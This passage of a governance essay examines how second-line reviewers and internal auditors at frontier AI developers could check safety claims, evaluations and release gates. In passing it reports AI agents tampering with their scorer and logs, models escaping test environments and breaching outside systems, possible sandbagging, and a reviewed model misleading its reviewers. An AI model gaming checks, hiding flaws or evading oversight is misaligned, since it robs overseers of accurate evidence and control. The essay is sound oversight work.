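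None of this guidance applied to AI developers. They can still borrow the definition and the three conditions, but the regulators with the most experience of effective challenge have not yet told banks how to apply it to the kind of system frontier developers build.

### Why expertise is scarce

A bank that doubts its formula for predicting loan defaults can compare it with a vendor's, or wait and compare its forecasts with actual defaults. A reviewer at a frontier developer often has no vendor's version to compare with, and can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a forecast was right. If five researchers invent a training method and the company uses it for a new model three months later, those five may be the only people who understand how the method could distort test results, and the reviewer has to question their work.

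Second-line reviewers can't easily consult outside experts, because details of training are trade secrets and some test results would help an attacker. An expert who has read only the public version of a risk report may also be judging a weaker or stronger argument than the one the company relied on.

A reviewer's knowledge also goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to decay faster than assurance about the systems or governance around it, because model designs and ways to bypass safeguards keep changing. At the pace of releases they report, a reviewer who spent six months mastering one method would finish after the next model was out.

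The shortage is less severe for other parts of the job. Gomez and colleagues think that ordinary IT and security skills transfer well to checking access controls, logs and monitoring, and that established audit methods can cover questions such as who may override a decision. The hardest claim for a reviewer to challenge is a researcher's claim that a model cannot do something.

### Reviewing a claim that a model cannot hide flaws in code

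Suppose a research lead claims that a new model cannot slip a security flaw past the engineers who check its code. In the final round of testing, her team told the model to hide a flaw in each of 60 changes to a program, and the engineers caught all 60. The second-line reviewer, a former bank risk manager, can read a spreadsheet and a log but has never trained a model.

The reviewer can begin with what the team did not test. Every flaw in the team's tests was confined to a single change, so he asks about a flaw spread over five changes that each look harmless. Other developers' tests may suggest further omissions, and Schuett recommends asking the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which tests those developers run. Some omissions are visible in the argument itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low, it objected that the case left out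 how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Noticing that kind of gap probably depends more on careful reading than on knowledge of training methods.

The log shows how hard the team tried to draw out the model's ability. The engineers needed an average of 4 minutes to find a flaw with the first set of instructions, 11 minutes after a week of better instructions, and 19 after two weeks. They still found every flaw, but the model was improving when the team stopped, so the reviewer has a good reason to ask for a third week.

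He then checks the test plan's history. Originally, a flaw counted as hidden if the engineers missed it for 15 minutes. Someone raised the limit to 30 minutes the day after the 19-minute average came in. Under the old limit, the model would have succeeded at least some of the time. The reviewer may not know which limit is right, but he can ask why it changed then and who approved the change.

A reviewer needs only school mathematics to check the error rates. Catching 60 out of 60 attempts does not show that the model always fails. If it could fool the engineers 2% of the time, they would still have a 0.98⁶⁰ chance, or about 30%, of catching all 60, and the model would succeed about 20 times in 1,000 attempts. The engineers also flagged 40 of 60 harmless changes as suspicious. At work they couldn't reject two-thirds of all harmless code, so they would have to be less suspicious and would probably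 miss more harmful changes.

Finally, he asks each tester privately whether she would sign the claim. One tester wanted to train the model to hide flaws, but the lead said there was no time. He could also ask the lead to write down her prediction before each new round of tests. Schuett suggests that internal auditors try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones, and the reviewer could use the same exercise to see whether the lead tends to guess too low.

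He still can't judge how closely the 60 changes resemble the company's real code, how much the extra training would have helped, or whether the model was doing badly on purpose. Experts disagree about such matters too. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed most about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is its ability to detect a real problem. The former banker should list questions like these as open in his review and say who could answer them.

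### Borrowing, training or hiring expertise

Lending the second line a few researchers for a year or two brings in expertise quickly, as long as they never review their own earlier work. A company could also require a cooling-off period before a researcher reviews anything by her old team, but with about three major releases a year, much of her useful knowledge would be out of date by the time it ended. It makes more sense to require a cooling-off period before she joins a team whose model she has approved, because that stops her from approving a model to win a place on the team. She may fall behind in her field while she is a reviewer, and she will want a good job to return to, which shouldn't be promised by an executive whose models she reviews.

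Training risk professionals in AI takes longer. Schuett mentions this route as well as the reverse, training AI experts in risk management. Someone from a bank is used to asking for records and has no attachment to a particular training method. After some months he may read evaluation reports well, but he is unlikely to catch up with people who do research all day. He may learn enough to follow the lead's explanation but not enough to see what is wrong with it. Such reviewers should start with logs, access rights and approvals, where their existing skills are most useful.

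Outside specialists can question the science immediately. METR received an unredacted version of the sabotage report along with other materials. It found the evidence generally clear but had concerns about the strength of the reasoning in several places. Few risk managers could offer that kind of challenge. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with four developers, METR also said that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement lets a company use outside expertise without publishing its secrets.

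Outside review requires contracts, security checks and staff time, and every extra reader could leak something. The specialists come from a small field and may hope to be invited back, so they have interests of their own. Someone also has to request the review. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request one for the August 2026 Risk Report.

### Making researchers write down their argument

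*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case especially helps a reviewer who isn't an expert, because the research lead has to state assumptions she might otherwise take for granted. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the older bank guidance, called for documents detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. Our research lead would have to write that engineers are as alert at work as they were during her test, and a former banker can see that this is doubtful.

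The main burden of a safety case is researchers' time, which came to about six months of work for Anthropic's pilot report. A safety case can also become advocacy, since its writers usually want to conclude that the model is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue goals of its own. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to failings specific to the company. They also worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. That would be a loss, but second-line reviewers would also gain little from safety cases that nobody may criticize.

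### Protecting dissent and allowing delay

Second-line reviewers can often get expert help most easily from a researcher inside the company who disagrees with the lead researcher, but most developers' safety frameworks do little to encourage such dissent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 8 of 12 companies 10% or less for a culture in which staff can speak up, though Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 90%. Anthropic's score rests largely on a channel for reporting breaches of its policy, but a tester who thinks that two weeks of elicitation were too few is not reporting a breach. She needs the right to attach a signed objection to the evaluation report, and some assurance that it won't affect her next promotion.

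Protecting a researcher who raises an objection also has drawbacks. Some objections will be wrong, and a few will come from people who dislike the lead or wanted the lead's job. The reviewer has to spend time on all of them, and because he lacks expertise, he will sometimes need help telling good objections from bad ones.

A second-line reviewer could have the power to hold a release for ten working days while somebody runs a missing test or a specialist reads the researchers' argument. After that, an executive could go ahead only by overruling the reviewer in writing, with a copy to the board. The time limit matters because a reviewer with an unlimited veto and little expertise may block a safe model out of caution, or approve a dangerous one for fear of looking foolish. Ten days is still a serious delay when rivals are close, and researchers may start to write whatever will get approved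 fastest.

The other remedies are weak without the power to delay. OpenAI's challenge function scored 50%, among the highest, yet the company's leadership can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group taking part. A developer that could adopt only two remedies should probably choose the power to delay and a few specialists on call, because together they let reviewers get answers to questions they can't settle themselves.

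### Using AI systems to review AI systems

A reviewer who cannot read 10,000 pages of logs can ask an AI system to search them. The system could also compare drafts of a test plan, redo the statistics or suggest tests that the team left out. Schuett notes that internal auditors in other industries already use AI, and that using AI to oversee AI is a common idea in technical safety research.

Little public evidence shows how well an AI system does as the second reader of a safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pilot in a different field, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who independently score bids for government contracts. Because the scores can't be compared with a certain right answer, the standard is that a person working with the AI system should do no worse than two people did.

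A frontier developer could use the same standard. It might plant five errors in each of ten old evaluation reports, then compare how many a pair of human reviewers finds with how many a human with an AI assistant finds. This would test the assistant on errors that somebody had thought of planting, so it would provide less evidence about unfamiliar ones. It would still be better evidence than a reviewer's impression that the assistant is capable.

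The obvious choice of assistant for a reviewer is the company's newest model, which may be the one under review. In our example, the reviewer would be asking a model that may be able to hide flaws in code to check the evidence about whether it can. What OpenAI's agents did to their scorer and logs makes this concern plausible. Even an honest model could mislead the reviewer, because it may have picked up in training the same blind spots that the researchers need to find. The 2011 bank guidance similarly warns that several models can fail at once if they rely on common assumptions, data or methods.

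An older model from the same company is less likely to protect the new one, but it is less capable and may share some of its training. A competitor's model is more independent, though the company would have to show it confidential evidence or run it on a secure system. Whichever model the reviewer uses, it should not be able to change the records.

The reviewer should also give more weight to the problems the assistant reports than to its reports that there are none. If it points to a changed threshold, he can check the file himself, but he learns very little if it reports no problems. The same applies to Claude's review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, where readers could judge the criticism for themselves.

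### Approval without scrutiny

A skeptic could say that the review makes matters worse. Before it, directors would have known that they were relying on the research lead. Afterwards, they read in their papers that the risk team has reviewed the claim, and they may stop asking questions. But the reviewer has checked dates, logs and percentages, while the claim depends on whether two weeks of effort were enough to draw out the model's abilities. The lead will also learn what the reviewer checks, so next time the lead will leave the threshold unchanged after the results and keep a tidy log, but may not improve the test.

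Checks by non-experts can be useful, though the skeptic is right about a reviewer who signs off on the whole claim. Someone with ordinary IT experience could have found faults like the file-permission problem in Anthropic's pilot or its models' unintended internet access. In our example, the late change to the time limit would be reason enough to send the test back.

Some claims are harder to challenge because no independent person at the company is competent to judge them. The 2011 guidance had a sensible rule for banks that could not carry out the necessary validation, for instance because they had too little data. They were to document this, tell users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. A frontier developer could do the same. The reviewer would tell the board that he had checked the records and the arithmetic, but that nobody outside the research team had judged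 whether the model could hide flaws if it tried harder. Until someone outside the team had made that judgment, the company might let the model write code only for programs that don't control its own security.

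## Internal audit as the third line

A reviewer who tells the board that nobody independent has assessed a claim has done their job, but the directors still don't know how often this happens or whether anyone assesses the claim later. Internal auditors can find out because they examine many decisions afterwards and had no part in making them.

### What auditors would look for

Schuett wants internal auditors to examine more than dangerous-capability evaluations. They could also test a developer's security, which he considered urgent because a RAND report had suggested that frontier developers could not defend themselves against advanced attackers. Auditors might hire outside hackers to try to break in, and separately check whether the company's programmers follow a published standard for secure software. If the hackers get in even though the programmers follow the standard, the board should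 worry that the standard is inadequate.

Auditors could also check whether the company keeps to its safety framework. In 2024 Schuett noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who would have to order one have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. They might complete every required form without giving the question much thought. To address this, Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Attending meetings is probably the most useful, since minutes rarely show how little time a committee spent on an important item. But auditors can only check the commitments a company has made, and a company can reduce what they have to check by committing to less.

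Some problems will reach auditors only if an employee reports them. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. Going to a journalist could spread dangerous information, and a manager might side with the lead. An internal auditor doesn't work for the managers and can take the matter to the board while keeping it inside the company.

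He admits that this is not a typical role for internal audit, and it needs care. If auditors arrive at a five-person team the week after one of its members complained, everyone will guess who it was. The auditors may have to include the team in a wider audit that gives no hint of the complaint.

Schuett writes that senior researchers may find internal auditors distracting and bureaucratic, and that executives who can be personally liable for mistakes may actively oppose them. Executives also find informal ways to influence an audit function that is formally independent. The benefits of internal audit then depend on individuals who can recognize a bad practice and are willing to report it.

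Schuett borrows six conditions for good audits from a 2008 study of information technology by Merhout and Havelka, including an established method, enough time and support from senior management. Frontier developers largely lack these three. Nobody had a method for auditing frontier AI when he wrote, the pressure to release models leaves little time, and the auditors need support from the same managers they audit. The board can make up for some of this, for instance by setting a deadline for answering auditors' requests and asking at every meeting which answers are overdue.

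### From a list of risks to a report

Schuett left open what internal auditors at a developer would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues answer much of this question with an audit cycle adapted from IIA standards. The auditors first read the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework to learn its goals and how much risk it accepts. They then rank its risks by likelihood and impact. In an illustrative risk register, a catastrophic cyberattack aided by the model and the theft of a model by a foreign state each score 15. A dangerous-capability evaluation that misses something important scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by insiders scores 8.

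The register lists five risks, none of which is a model acting on its own inside the company. Gomez and colleagues offer it only as a sample, and elsewhere they count autonomous behaviour among the main dangers. A few months after they published it, OpenAI's agents were breaking out of their test environments. Auditors who plan their work from a register will miss the risks it leaves out, so they should keep some time for areas that nobody has ranked as risky.

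Next, the auditors list what they could examine. Gomez and colleagues trace how the cyberattack could happen and look for a control at each step. An evaluation should reveal the model's hacking ability before release. A filter should block harmful answers, monitoring should catch misuse that gets past the filter, and an incident team should contain the damage. The people who approved the release should have weighed all of this. The auditors could audit any of these controls, but some, such as the incident team, protect against several risks at once, so auditing them is a better use of time.

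The chief audit executive turns the list into a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The sample plan allots 100 days to cyber evaluations in the first quarter, 100 days to filters in the second and 80 days to incident response in the third. Directors should also ask what the plan leaves out. The sample plan omits the decision to release a model, although that decision is on the list of candidates.

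In the testing stage, auditors ask whether each control would work if people followed it, and then whether people do follow it. Gomez and colleagues give an example of a finding about incident logs, in which the company's normal retention rules had purged important data before investigators could use it. The auditors rate the problem as medium and recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Managers respond in writing, with a deadline and a named owner, and the report goes to them and to the board. Later the auditors return for evidence that the records now survive, so that a manager can't close the finding just by saying it has been dealt with.

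### Models, systems and governance

Auditors can't cover everything, and Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope into three layers. In a model-level audit, auditors might test whether a filter still blocks harmful answers when a skilled user tries to get around it. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, may delay a release and goes out of date fastest. It also can't show whether someone could steal the model.

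A system-level audit tests whether the company would notice an attack and could stop it. Its findings stay valid longer than findings about a particular model, because companies change their logging and access controls less often than their models. But auditors could establish that monitoring works well without learning how often users get past the filters.

A governance-level audit covers who may approve a release or overrule an objection, and what the board hears about it. It is the cheapest of the three and relies mostly on interviews and documents. It can miss bad controls at a company with good procedures. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which the attackers used.

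The sample plan starts with model evaluations because they carry the highest remaining risk in the example. That is the right order for a company that already has auditors who understand evaluations. A laboratory with a new audit function would do better to start with governance and systems, where it can hire experienced people and where its findings will still apply to the next model.

### What auditors may see

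Auditors need free access to information, but frontier developers have an unusually good reason to hesitate. Someone who copied the weights of a dangerous model could do enormous harm, and every extra person with access gives thieves another target. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types so that a company can show auditors part of it rather than all or none.

| Type | Examples | Sensitivity | What auditors can't do without it |
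|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes | Low | Plan audits or examine governance properly |
| Procedural | Evaluation methods, system documentation | Moderate | Judge whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Tell whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Highest | Audit models, or most technical systems |

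Under tiered access, generalist auditors read policies and governance records on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators may also see weights, attack logs and security investigations. The evaluators examine this additional material in a clean room, a closed computing environment from which they cannot remove it. The company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, cuts off the outside network and records what each evaluator does. Evaluators may have to visit a secure room at headquarters to see the most sensitive items.

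A company can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries an evaluator may make. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspected the hidden reasoning of the models o3 and o4-mini for signs of scheming.

These precautions are sensible, but managers could misuse them. If a research executive decides which tier an auditor belongs to, that executive controls what the board can learn about their own department. The chief audit executive should therefore assign the tiers, and any dispute with the security team should go to the board. The clean room's activity records reveal what the auditors are investigating, so these records should go to a security officer whose work is not under audit.

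Sometimes the company will still refuse access. Gomez and colleagues would then have the auditors offer only "limited assurance", which rests on less evidence than the usual "reasonable assurance", and explain what they could not examine. Directors need that explanation because a finding of no problems could otherwise mean that the auditors read a policy but were not allowed to see the logs.

### An internal head with outside specialists

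It matters who employs the auditors, partly because of the problem of access. In-house auditors work within the company's own security and can follow a problem for years. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and auditors who come from a safety team may check controls they helped design.

An accounting or consulting firm can start sooner than a new in-house team, and it brings tested methods and experience from other companies. But the developer must either share secrets with the firm or limit what it can audit, and a firm that also sells advice to the developer's managers has a reason to please them.

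Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists. For an audit of cyber evaluations, she would set the question, hire two penetration testers and explain to them how the company works. She would still be there a year later to check whether managers had fixed the problems the specialists found. She could also withhold the most sensitive material from the specialists and give them checked answers to their questions instead. In its external review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR likewise relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly.

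Gomez and colleagues rate this mixed arrangement best or joint best on independence, expertise and cost. On information security, they rate only a fully in-house team higher. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. A simpler argument for the arrangement is that in-house staff can remember what earlier audits found, which a succession of contractors won't.

The mix of in-house and outsourced audit work can also change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AI lab could do something similar, provided it hired a chief audit executive at the start.

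The chief audit executive is the weak point, because outside specialists who see only what she passes on depend on her honesty. If senior managers have won her over, the specialists' reputations will make a selective account more convincing. The specialists should be free to tell the audit committee directly about any of their requests that she or the company refused.

### Release dates and audit dates

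Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance and stable systems, but expect findings about models to become outdated much sooner. They would repeat some audits every quarter or half-year, for instance after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

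They distinguish how often auditors carry out an audit from how often they revise the plan. Revising the plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time, while each extra audit also takes time from the researchers and engineers who must answer questions. So a developer can revise its plan every quarter even if it can't carry out audits that often. In their example, Anthropic described criminals in August 2025 who used its model for cyberattacks that people still closely directed. By November it was describing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan from the summer would have had the wrong priorities by the end of the year.

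For urgent problems, Gomez and colleagues suggest a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. Even this is slow compared with the pace of recent releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol 77 days later, on 9 July. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 56 days after that, on 3 September.

If auditors had begun a rapid review on the day of each release, with the next model in mind, the first review would have ended between 4 and 18 June, three to five weeks before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. The second would have ended between 20 August and 3 September. If it had ended on 3 September, the board would have received the report on the day the rollout of Astra began.

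This calculation overstates the time auditors have, because a company doesn't have the next model's final test results on the day it releases the current one. If testing ends two weeks before a release, a six-week review of the results will finish four weeks after the release.

A full audit may take even longer. Gomez and colleagues do not say whether the 100 days in their sample plan are days of one person's work or calendar days. In the first case, five auditors would need four weeks. In the second, the audit would take longer than both gaps between OpenAI's releases.

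Developers acknowledge how quickly they release models. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Anthropic has told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Internal auditors who wait for finished evaluations would have even less time.

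Auditors should spend most of their time on controls that stay in place from one release to the next, and do only a few quick checks before each release.

| Audit work | When to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tested model with the one about to go out | Before each release | The comparison can be automatic |
| Check for missing tests, missing approvals and open objections | Before each release | The records already exist |
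| Examine the test plan and thresholds | Before testing starts | Nobody needs the finished model |
| Judge whether testers drew out the model's full abilities | Across several models, mostly after release | Specialists may have to repeat tests |
| Test filters, monitoring and incident response | On a fixed schedule | They protect many models |
| Examine who can approve or overrule | Yearly, and after a reorganization | These powers change rarely |

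OpenAI's reorganization in July 2026 would have justified an unscheduled audit of the last kind. PYMNTS reports that the company's safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Chen argued that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, and he may be right. But the change also places safety staff under an executive who is responsible for research. An auditor could check whether they objected less often or less strongly afterward.

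If managers treat the auditor's report on a quick check as permission to release a model, she becomes one of the people who approve releases and can no longer give the board an independent view of how well the approval process works. She should tell the executive who decides and the board's committee what is missing, and leave the decision to them.

Some automated checks could run all the time. Gomez and colleagues call this continuous auditing and think it works best for technical systems, where software can collect evidence without interrupting anyone. It is the least mature of their options. Somebody must check the auditing software, which must draw on records that the company's AI agents can't alter.

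An audit after the release is often soon enough for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. But a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so its board should have the main evaluations audited before the release and accept a delay of six to eight weeks.

### A sample audit of a release gate

A release gate is the set of tests and approvals that a model must pass before customers can use it. The gate is a good subject for an early audit because it applies to every model and most of the evidence is records. The developer in this sample is invented, but several of the checks come from Gomez and colleagues.

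| Part | Sample audit |
|---|---|
| Question | Did each model released in the past year pass the tests and approvals that the safety framework requires, in the form that customers received? |
| Evidence | Safety framework, test reports, approvals, written objections, release logs, and digital fingerprints of the tested and released models |
| Test | For all 12 releases, reconstruct the order of events, compare the fingerprints, and interview the people who approved or objected |
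| Finding | High risk: engineers changed three models after testing, and the company released two of them without repeating any tests. The executive who approved them did not know. |
| Board action | Have the second line test both models within ten days. Make the chief technology officer responsible for blocking any release whose fingerprint doesn't match. Ask the auditors to check the next two releases. |

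A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one of the model's weights, the code will almost certainly be different, so an auditor can detect a change without understanding the model or seeing its weights.

The auditors looked at all 12 releases because there were few of them and because people are most likely to skip a step in minor updates. If they had sampled only the three biggest releases, they might have found nothing.

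The managers might reply that the engineers only compressed the two models to make them cheaper to run. Compression may have done no harm, but the auditors don't need to settle this, because they found that nobody at the company had checked. If every small change triggered the full set of tests, engineers would soon look for a way around the rule, so the managers could propose a list of changes that need only a few repeat tests and ask the second line to approve it.

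The fingerprints would not reveal a filter that somebody had accidentally switched off. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its safeguards could be inadvertently disabled and that its checks on customers vary with how they reach the model. The auditors could have a specialist send the same forbidden requests through each route that customers use and compare the answers.

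Internal auditors could also look for a case in which the framework stopped or substantially changed a release, as Gomez and colleagues suggest. Twelve approvals in a row don't prove that the framework is useless, since all 12 models may have been safe, but the auditors should ask to see the model that came closest to failing. If nobody can name one, directors have reason to wonder what it would take for a model to fail.

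### Internal audit at developers in late 2026

In 2024 Schuett knew of no frontier developer with an internal audit function, though this was probably more accurate for the laboratories than for the large technology companies. Microsoft has since made the clearest public commitment to internal audit, in its framework for frontier models. Alphabet has internal auditors, and Meta presumably does too, but it is unclear whether they examine dangerous capabilities or only accounts, data centres and security. The main safety documents of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no similar commitment, though Anthropic has had more reason to employ internal auditors since it filed to go public.

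If the two companies have internal auditors, they most likely audit finance and security. Schuett observes that internal audit has traditionally focused heavily on finance. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers already obtained security certificates and outside tests of particular models, but found little evidence of assurance about company-wide governance or compliance with a safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires assurance about the most serious risks, may push developers to fill this gap.

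A new audit function at Anthropic would need protection from the company's founders as well as its managers. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The chief audit executive should therefore report to a committee of directors elected by the trust, and only that committee should be able to dismiss her.

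Schuett expects the first developer with an internal audit function to get most of the public-relations benefit. This gives a company a reason to set one up, but a weak function might earn the same praise. He mentions a similar worry about external audits, that an organization's reputation may benefit more from appearing to be audited than from anything the auditors find. A developer could address this worry about its internal audits without revealing secrets by publishing how many of last year's audits examined a model evaluation or a release decision, and how many of the resulting problems its managers had failed to fix on time.

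## What each line does at training, internal deployment and release

By the time an internal auditor examines a release gate, the model is finished. The developer has trained it for months and has often let its own staff use it. Either step may have gone ahead without anyone approving it.

### Risks that arise before release

A dangerous model can do harm before it has any customers. Gomez and colleagues list three ways this could happen: outsiders may steal the model, insiders may misuse it, and the model may take harmful actions on its own.

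Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished product. Filters that block a customer's dangerous requests do not protect these copies, because a thief can run the model without the filters. Developers therefore need security against theft in place before training produces a copy worth stealing. An employee who wants to misuse a model may also face fewer obstacles than a customer, since researchers sometimes need a version without filters.

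A model can take harmful actions during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the model learns from the scores. Some tasks require it to write and run programs, so it is already acting on real computers while its behaviour is still changing. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had since run tests and believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If that is right, customers were using OpenAI's models with stronger safeguards than its own testers were. A release gate could not have corrected this, because it covers only the version that customers get.

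Most developers accept in principle that they may have to halt a model's development as well as its deployment. When METR compared twelve safety policies in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. If a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, the company must have security controls during development, but other safeguards can wait until release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This rule is sensible, but it only helps if someone tests the model during training.

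### Five decisions about one model

Suppose a developer plans to train an AI system that can work alone on software projects for several days. The table applies the three lines model to five decisions about that system. No developer appears to have published an arrangement quite like this one.

| Decision | First line submits | Second line challenges | Who decides | Internal audit can later verify | What stops the process |
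|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | A forecast of the model's abilities, a security plan and a schedule of tests | Whether the forecast is too low and whether the security would suit a stronger model | Chief technology officer, unless the chief risk officer vetoes the run | Whether approval came first and covered the run that took place | No approved safety argument, or security below the required level |
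| Continue training after a check | Test results for the latest saved copy, alerts and changes to the plan | Weak tests and alerts that nobody has explained | Research lead if results match the forecast, otherwise the chief technology officer | Whether anyone skipped a test or dismissed an alert without a reason | Abilities above the forecast, a missing test, or a model acting outside its limits |
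| Let employees use the model | A list of users, tasks, tools and systems the model may reach | Whether the tests justify that much access | An executive whose own teams are not waiting to use it | Whether actual access matched approved access | Poor evidence about the model's behaviour, or no working monitor |
| Release the model | Results for the exact version customers will get, safeguards and remaining risks | Thresholds, generous readings and signed objections | Chief executive, with any veto going to the board's risk committee | Whether the tested and released versions match | A failed safeguard, a missing test or a veto |
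| Respond to an incident | A timeline, preserved logs and a proposed fix | Whether the cause is clear and whether other models share it | The employee on call stops the activity, and a senior executive decides when to restart it | How long detection and stopping took, and whether the fix lasted | A likely breach of a security limit, until someone shows it was a false alarm |

The decision to start training is the hardest to review because there is no model to test. The research lead might forecast that the model will complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks. The second line can compare this forecast with earlier models and the computing power she wants to use, and it can require her to put the number in writing, but it can't prove her wrong. If a copy of the model saved halfway through training completes 45% of the tasks, the chief technology officer's approval no longer covers the run, because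 it was for a security plan designed for a weaker model. Training should then stop until somebody has reviewed the plan again, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Senior executives can't approve every check during a run that lasts for months, so the research lead can reasonably decide by herself as long as the results stay within the forecast. This gives her a reason to forecast high. A high forecast would be useful because she would then need a stricter security plan from the start.

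One person should be able to stop a training run without asking anybody, but restarting it should require a senior executive's approval and a written reason. If an employee on call stops a run by mistake, the company loses some hours of work and can continue from the last saved copy, whereas if she wrongly lets it continue, the loss may be permanent and may fall on someone outside the company.

Gomez and colleagues warn that auditing a model may be infeasible while developers are changing it rapidly before release, so at the early points internal auditors would do better to check the environment and the records. Auditors can also compare decisions across models. If the research lead's forecasts were too low for three models in a row, the board should know that the company has been approving security plans based on bad forecasts.

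### Why internal deployment needs its own approval

A company can start using a model internally without anyone noticing that a decision was needed. For example, a researcher might give five colleagues access, and they might find the model useful. A month later, 500 people could be using it without anyone having approved the wider access, and the model could be able to change the company's code.

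OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures by a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. The failures occurred during limited internal use, and OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught them. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more control, and then restored limited access.

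OpenAI concluded that the experience showed the value of gradual deployment. That is fair, because a small group of employees found these problems after testing had missed them. The miss also means that a good test result is weak evidence that a model is ready for thousands of employees. A company should begin with few users and little access, and someone should have to approve each large increase in either.

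OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 applied to models the company had deployed externally. It covered internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model might circumvent oversight. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

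Before internal deployment, a reviewer should ask for evidence of what the model tends to do when a task is difficult or someone denies it permission, as well as what it is able to do. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes (closed computing environments) and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model to behave well. Employees who want the model to do practical work have to give it more access, so the company then depends more on the model's own behaviour.

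OpenAI also wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that the board's safety committee may oversee them. It is unclear which cases must go to either body. If the team that wants to use a model can decide its case is too minor for the advisory group, the gate has the same weakness as Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses, which depend on product teams to report their own hard cases.

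### Safety cases before training

A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for putting this into practice before its frontier training runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that they cover containment, monitoring, and training the model to behave as intended. Staff would check the training tasks for ways to earn a high score by cheating, and penalize models that cheat. They would measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and training could not continue if the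 result exceeded a set limit. They would also use copies of the model from earlier in training to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can edit afterwards.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the safety case. Before the run, staff would also write down their dissent in a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This is a good way to get objections from people who don't want to accuse a colleague of carelessness.

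In the three lines model, the research lead and chief scientist are first line. The head of safety is closest to a second-line reviewer, provided all three must approve and the head of safety does not report to either of the others. Mowshowitz would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too, so that one level of management does not hold all the power to approve. Giving staff a say seems useful, but giving the board a vote on every training run seems less so, because directors would later have to judge their own decisions. The board could instead hear cases in which the three approvers disagreed.

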